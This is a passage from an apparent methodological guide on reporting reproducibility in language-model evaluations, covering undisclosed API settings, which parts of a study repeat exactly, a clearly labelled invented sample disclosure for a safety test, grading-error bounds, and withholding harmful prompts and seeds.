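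Outsiders using an API know much less, and should say so. *Ask a Language Model for Lottery Numbers* (2026), which reports 200 calls to each of six commercial models, is a good example. For each model, it lists the name requested, the name returned and the web address of the service. The researchers sent no temperature or seed, and recorded the providers' default settings as unknown. They also noted that one service, Perplexity's Sonar, searches the web by default. Because leaving a setting out can change what the model does, evaluators should list the settings they didn't send as well as those they did.

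The record also shows two limits of the experiment. The researchers requested "mistral-large-latest" and got the same name back, but that name doesn't identify a version because "latest" can refer to a different model next month. They also made all the calls between 09:05 and 09:08 on one day, so the results contain no evidence about other times of day.

An outside evaluator can also send the same requests repeatedly with greedy decoding and report how much the answers vary. *Introducing Background Temperature to Characterise Hidden Randomness in Large Language Models* expresses this variation as a single number, which would let readers compare services. On a commercial service, the number would reflect both rounding and any other changes the provider made, so the evaluator shouldn't attribute it to numerical noise alone.

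### Saying which parts repeat exactly

Calling a whole evaluation "reproducible" hides the fact that some parts repeat exactly and others don't. In *Does the way we write a theory change the program*, Panossian (2026) had two commercial models turn written theories into small programs, then analysed the programs with ordinary software. An appendix handles the distinction well by dividing the work into three layers that reproduce in different ways. Anyone can rerun the analysis on the stored responses and get exactly the published results, but Panossian warns readers not to expect the whole study to replay bit for bit.

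*What Proves You Wrong* (2026) takes a similar approach with a benchmark of research ideas. Its authors archived every raw response and wrote their analysis to read only from the archive. They also report fixing all random seeds, and list one for building the benchmark and two for the statistics. None of these seeds controls what a commercial model writes. The paper makes this clear by noting that commercial services don't guarantee identical outputs, but a report that said only "all seeds fixed" could easily mislead readers.

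For a typical safety test, the layers could be generating the answers, grading them and calculating the statistics. The model, results and file hash in this sample disclosure are invented:

> We tested Example-32B (weights hash 7f3a91, BF16) on 500 harmful requests at temperature 1, using seeds 1 to 10 for each request. We ran standard vLLM on four H100 GPUs and have archived the software container. Seeds 1 to 5 ran on a quiet server and seeds 6 to 10 on a busy one, and we cleared the cache between runs. We made no other runs. Of 5,000 answers, 90 were harmful (42 from the quiet server and 48 from the busy one), so the safe-answer rate was 98.2%. The harmful answers came from 30 requests. The 95% interval is ±0.3 points for these 500 requests, which covers sampling and numerical noise, and ±0.8 points for similar requests, which also covers variation between requests. Neither interval includes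 grading errors. People confirmed all 90 harmful labels and found no harmful answers among 500 that the judge model had passed. A rerun will produce different answers, but we will count it as consistent if it uses ten new seeds and its safe-answer rate is within 0.4 points of ours. The judge used greedy decoding in a deterministic mode, so its labels should repeat exactly on the same configuration. Recomputing the statistics from the stored labels gives exactly the same results. We have not tested any public service that runs this model.

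The margin for a rerun is wider than the ±0.3 interval because the rerun adds its own noise, which multiplies the uncertainty by √2. Grading errors could matter more than either kind of run-to-run noise. By the rule of three, even if a random sample of 500 passed answers contains no harmful ones, up to about 0.6% of all passed answers could still be harmful. That would be about 29 more harmful answers, enough to lower the score by 0.6 points.

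### The costs of disclosure

Full disclosure takes work, and few readers want several pages of software versions. A report can put a statement like the sample in its main text and the rest in a data file. The International Network accepts that some evaluators can't do everything, but doesn't say what they should do first. A sensible rule is to start by recording whatever they can't recover later, such as the model name the service returned and how busy the server was. They can recalculate error bars afterward.

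Developers may want to keep some of this information secret, such as batch records and engine details that could help competitors. Under the EU code, they can share evaluation data and code securely with the AI Office instead of publishing them. The *Overview of the Code of Practice* from artificialintelligenceact.eu explains that developers must also submit a safety report before releasing a model and update it as risks change. Publishing a hash of the confidential records would let an inspector detect any later changes.

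Safety tests also produce text that nobody should publish, such as working instructions for a weapon. Publishing the questions can spoil a test, because future models may train on them. Evaluators can instead release a label for each answer, linked to a question number. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* does this for licensing reasons. It releases its ratings without the benchmark's text, which readers must get from the original source under its own licence.

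If an evaluation was bitwise-deterministic and the weights are public, anyone with the prompt, the seed and the serving configuration could regenerate harmful answers that the report left out. The evaluator should therefore also withhold the prompts and seeds behind those answers, and share them only with researchers who need to check the result. Under standard serving, withholding only the seeds offers little protection. If a prompt produces a harmful answer nine times out of ten, almost any seed will produce one, so the evaluator has to withhold the prompt itself.
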